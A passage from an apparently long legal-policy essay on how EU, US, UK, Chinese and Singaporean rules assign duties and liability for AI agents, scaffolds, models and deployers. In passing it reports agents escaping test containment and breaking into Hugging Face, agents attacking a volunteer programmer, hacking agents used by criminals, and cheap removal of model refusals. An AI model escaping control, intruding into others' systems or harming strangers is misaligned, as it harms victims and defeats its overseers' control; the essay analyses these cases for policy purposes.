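A careless description can also make a system high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough if the examples and advertising suggest otherwise. Auto-GPT's creator offered it for any task, and many general-purpose agents are advertised in similar terms. Taken literally, the draft would remove the open-source exemption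 for many of them. The draft dates from May, and even the final guidelines won't bind the courts, but a company that publishes a scaffold has good reason to word its project page carefully.

The newest bans show how the EU can impose a duty on people who publish code without forbidding publication. They cover AI systems intended to produce the prohibited sexual material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that providers must respond to known misuse with corrections that are reasonable for how they distribute the system, and it mentions open-source releases. A publisher who can't recall old copies would presumably have to fix the current version. The Act has no comparable ban for hacking agents.

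### The firm that screens job applicants

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Lawyers at DLA Piper point out that human approval doesn't necessarily change this. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

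If the firm uses a general-purpose scaffold for hiring, it may become the scaffold's provider as well as its deployer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still supply documents and technical access unless it clearly specified that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A scaffold's publisher can therefore save a lot of work by including such a statement.

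From December 2027, the firm will have to do roughly the following:

1. Before use, manage the system's risks, document how it works, check that it complies and register it in an EU database. The firm does the check itself, since hiring tools don't need an outside inspector.
2. Assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.
3. Tell applicants that it is using such a system. If the system also covers existing staff, the firm must tell them and their representatives in advance.
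4. Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the authorities if it appears to present a risk.

Rejected applicants will be able to get an explanation of the decision and complain to a national authority. Most breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. But an ordinary private employer won't have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, because Article 27 mainly requires that of public bodies, companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers.

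A free scaffold makes the first step harder because the firm must document a program that volunteers wrote. Article 25(4) exempts people who publish open-source tools from having to sign a cooperation agreement with the firm, so it has to understand the code itself or buy a finished product from someone who does. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this provision among the exemptions for open source. Without it, a company could create obligations for developers who had never heard of it just by choosing their software.

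The firm could use the scaffold in December 2026 without meeting any of these high-risk duties. It would still have to obey ordinary laws against discrimination and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone.

### The private user whose agent harms a stranger

Private users have no duties as deployers. Article 3(4) excludes anyone who uses a system in "a personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) confirms this for individuals. They don't have to monitor the agent, keep its logs or tell anyone that it wrote a message.

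An agent might publish an attack on a volunteer programmer, as happened to Scott Shambaugh. If the company behind the agent is a provider, the victim can complain that the agent's design didn't make clear that an AI was involved. The victim can use only the country's ordinary law, such as defamation law, against the user. The same is true when an agent sends hundreds of unwanted messages or cancels someone else's gym booking.

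Parliament and the member states had an understandable reason for the exclusion, since few people would accept inspections of how their family uses software at home. But the exclusion made more sense when a private person's AI mostly answered questions. An amateur's mistakes have much wider effects when the AI is an agent such as OpenClaw.

It is also unclear where personal use ends. An agent that manages a family's calendar is plainly personal, but one that sells services for its owner, as Automaton was supposed to, probably isn't. An OpenClaw user who connects a work account to an agent at home may be a deployer for only some of the agent's tasks.

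### The duties on general-purpose models

All three people would probably use another company's model. Under Article 53, that company must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. It must also prepare technical documents for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model. Developers who release the weights under an open-source licence don't have to prepare these documents, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there.

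Both exemptions disappear if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than

*10²⁵ floating-point operations*

which are the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and according to its answers on agents, the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The developer must then test the model against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open weights bring no discount on any of this.

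People who alter an open model mostly avoid these duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, they become the provider of the altered version only if the change used more than about a third of the computing power of the original training, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, which is small next to the companies it oversees (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

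The Act might be difficult to apply to OpenAI's July test. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing on models and systems from the Act before they reach the market, but it doesn't exempt tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its prototype was unreleased and the test internal, but the Commission could answer that the test stopped being internal when the agents reached Hugging Face.

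### American laws on large developers

The closest American laws come from the states, and they concern only the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and tell the state about the risks of models they use internally. Companies normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

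The law defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident like the July intrusion would qualify mainly if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that causes another company weeks of work may not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law imposes duties on a person who writes a scaffold or someone who merely runs an agent. Hobbyists therefore don't need a lawyer, but a state can learn a great deal about a model without learning anything about the software that lets people use it for an attack.

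The firm that screens job applicants may still have duties under other laws, depending on where it hires. New York City, for example, requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates.

US senators from both parties introduced two AI bills in September 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let people sue the developer of a defective AI system and, in some cases, the deployer.

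A year later, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found members of Congress, former law enforcement officials and lawyers still divided over whether existing or new laws should apply to companies whose agents break into computers. In December 2025, President Trump had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, so some of the state rules may not survive.

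### Code as speech

An American law against publishing scaffolds would face a constitutional problem, because courts have treated source code as speech. The leading cases began in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as export.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. The decision isn't binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again.

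Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers source code, but that what code does affects how much protection it gets. The court sent the case back to a lower court.

These rulings limit bans on publication but don't rule them out. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but considered the order aimed at its function. Under the test they used, a restriction must serve a substantial public interest and not burden much more speech than necessary.

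A ban on scaffolds would have to meet a similar test, which makes marginal risk a legal question as well as a practical one. If ten similar hacking agents are already public, the government will struggle to show that suppressing an eleventh protects anybody. It would have a better case for a narrow order against a finished attack tool with no close substitutes. The text of a prompt, like the one that researchers in Illinois withheld in 2024, is ordinary English and probably has the strongest protection. Protection for model weights is less certain, because people can't read them the way they read source code.

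None of this gives anyone the right to run an agent against someone else's computer. A state can punish such an attack without restricting publication of the agent, which is one reason to place duties on deployers.

### Laws against supplying hacking tools

Other countries can punish some publishers directly. In Britain it is a crime to supply a program believing it is likely to help someone commit a computer offence. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally distribute programs designed mainly for such offences, if they mean others to commit them. In serious cases, China's criminal law punishes people who supply programs made specially for breaking into computers, or who supply any program to someone they know is breaking in.

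All three depend on purpose, knowledge or belief. A developer who publishes a hacking agent for authorised testers therefore has a reasonable defence at first, but it weakens as reports of abuse come in. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code after such reports. We don't know whether the law influenced him, but such a rule gives a publisher good reason to stop distributing a tool that criminals use. The rule hardly affects general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw or Hermes, which weren't designed mainly for crime.

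### Liability instead of permission

Liability lets people run an agent without asking first, but makes them pay if they cause harm through carelessness. A well-known American test for carelessness comes from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A person who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a sandbox would cost $1,000 and remove a 1% chance that an agent does $1 million of damage to a stranger. The expected loss is $10,000, so the owner should have used the sandbox.

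The test doesn't require anyone to define an agent or measure its autonomy, and it applies to private users, whom the AI Act leaves out. But it only changes behaviour if the user expects to pay. Someone with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so the 1% risk costs them an expected $200, which is less than the $1,000 sandbox. Compulsory insurance could close this gap, as it does for cars, but insurers would need accident data, which hardly exists yet.

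OpenAI can pay, so the lawsuits over its agents are a better test of whether courts will hold a deployer responsible. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that it tested experimental models without enough containment or monitoring despite warning signs, gave the public misleading assurances and broke California law (Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents and Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI admits the intrusion, but no court has yet ruled on whether its precautions and disclosures were adequate.

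The state also counts at least 80 occasions on which OpenAI admitted losing control of agents during tests. Jones points out that these incidents varied and were not all break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. The figure would still help the state if it is evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, because that bears on *P* in Hand's formula.

There is at least one other case besides California's. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September. At the time, Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question.

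### Does computer-crime law fit an agent?

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prosecutors must prove that the accused intentionally entered a computer without authorisation and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A criminal who uses ARTEX to attack a bank clearly meets this requirement. That is much harder to prove against OpenAI, because nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

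Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but it assumes that the law would treat an agent like an employee. An employee can intend a crime, and courts can sometimes attribute that intent to the company. It isn't established that software can have intent in the legal sense, or that courts would attribute it to a company.

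Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't bring such a case under the present law. He also doubted that an amendment would help, since computer-crime laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly claim ignorance, and that after several incidents every developer knows what its agents may do.

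Kajunju is right that repeated incidents make ignorance a weak excuse. But what prosecutors have to prove is closer to knowing that these agents are entering this computer than to knowing that agents sometimes escape. His argument fits negligence or recklessness better. Congress could make it an offence to recklessly run an agent that breaks into a computer, which would also cover a private user who ignored obvious warnings. The offence would need careful limits to avoid deterring people who test agents for dangerous behaviour.

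Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the statute bars claims for negligently designed software. Someone harmed by a badly written scaffold would have to rely on other law, usually state law. Johnson also mentions that the Federal Trade Commission could treat unauthorised hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice. This approach avoids the problem of intent, but it is designed for businesses and would be of little use against a hobbyist.

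### When the publisher is unpaid and lives abroad

Suppose an unpaid developer in another country publishes an agent, and a stranger uses it to rob a bank. The bank would meet several obstacles if it sued the developer:

- A court at home may have no authority over someone who merely posted code on a public site.
- The developer will argue that the thief caused the loss, since the thief chose the target and ran the program.
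- Even if the bank wins, a foreign court may refuse to enforce the judgment, and the developer may have no money.

The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name a representative in the United States who can receive lawsuits. A company that wants American customers would probably comply. An individual who earns nothing from the code could ignore the rule with few consequences.

European law largely places liability on those who earn money from software, rather than on unpaid publishers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a defect caused certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property or loss of private data, but they don't have to prove carelessness. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer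 that builds such software into a product can be liable for the software's defects. Microsoft built its Scout agent on OpenClaw, so it can be liable for defects in OpenClaw if it sells Scout to European consumers.

This arrangement is sensible because Microsoft can inspect the code, buy insurance and pay compensation. But it leaves a gap when a private person downloads an agent directly from a volunteer project. If the agent harms a stranger, the stranger may be able to claim compensation only from the user, who often has no more money than the volunteer.

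A bank that has lost money to an anonymous thief would have difficulty holding the host of the code liable instead. American law gives online platforms broad protection from liability for what users post, and EU law protects hosts that don't know about illegal content. The bank may therefore have nobody to sue, and an order to remove the code wouldn't recover its money.

### Singapore, Britain and China

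In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents, one of the few official documents written specifically for this technology. It asks organisations to assess the risks and limit an agent's access before deploying it, make people accountable for it and decide where they must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and teach users to use it responsibly. These steps address most of what went wrong when OpenClaw users gave their agents more access than they could supervise, but the people who most need the framework are unlikely to read it.

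A regulator's letter, such as the one UK regulators issued on 16 November 2026, has similar limits. It can explain what regulators expect of firms under existing law, but it can't create a new offence or a licensing scheme.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover companies that offer services to the public, but not organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such services. A scaffold on a code-hosting site doesn't fit these categories well. The restrictions on OpenClaw in state offices targeted an agent directly, but they were workplace rules and did not apply to private users.

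### Proposals to license or register agents

Some people want deployers to get permission before running powerful agents. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed an "autonomy passport" that would require highly capable agents to be on a federal register before deployment. It also wanted the government to be able to recall dangerous agents, and people to oversee agents where mistakes are especially harmful.

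With a register, officials would know which agents exist and whom to contact when one misbehaves. Investigators of the ARTEX attacks had only internet scans. A register could also establish who is responsible for an Automaton whose creator has lost interest.

One objection is that agents change too easily to be registered only once. In the ARTEMIS test, the same model did far better in some scaffolds than in others, so a regulator who approved either the model or the scaffold would have learned little about how the two performed together. OpenClaw users can switch models, add skills and grant new permissions in minutes. A register of deployments would be more useful than a register of products, but it would have many more entries, most of them for harmless tasks.

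Criminals also won't register, but a register could make it easier to act against them. If cloud companies and banks dealt only with registered agents, an unregistered one would have fewer places to run and fewer ways to spend money. Prosecutors could also charge someone for running an unregistered agent before they could prove an attack. But neither would help much against a hacker abroad who runs open weights on a private machine.

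A licensing requirement would burden small developers most, because OpenAI can employ people to fill in forms, while a hobbyist would probably give up. If the licence were a condition of publishing code, it would also look a lot like the scheme that Bernstein challenged.

A better model may be the rules for drones. Americans can publish drone plans freely, but they must register most drones before flying them outdoors, and many drones must broadcast an identifier. A similar rule for agents would require registration only when a deployer gives an agent certain powers, such as spending large sums, controlling critical equipment or running hundreds of copies at once. One weakness of the comparison is that people can see a drone overhead but may not be able to tell an unregistered agent from a person at a keyboard.

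The EU already has a limited register. Providers must enter most high-risk systems in its database before use, and public authorities must record their use of these systems. The duty to register depends on a system's purpose rather than its autonomy, and from December 2027 it should be possible to see how well this works.

| Rule | What it attaches to | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model | Authors of scaffolds, and most people who alter open weights |
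| EU AI Act, transparency | Use: contact with people or generated content | Private users and non-commercial publishers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Use | Private users, and anyone whose use isn't listed |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Model | Authors of scaffolds, deployers and smaller developers |
| Laws against supplying hacking tools | Code, together with purpose, knowledge or belief | Publishers of general-purpose agents |
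| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Use, if intentional | Deployers whose agents break in by accident, and attackers out of reach abroad |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product | Unpaid publishers of open-source code |
| Negligence | Harm | Deployers whom nobody can find or who can't pay |
| Singapore's framework | Use, voluntarily | Anyone who ignores it |
| Autonomy passport (proposed) | Use of highly capable agents | Criminals, and owners of weaker agents that still do harm |
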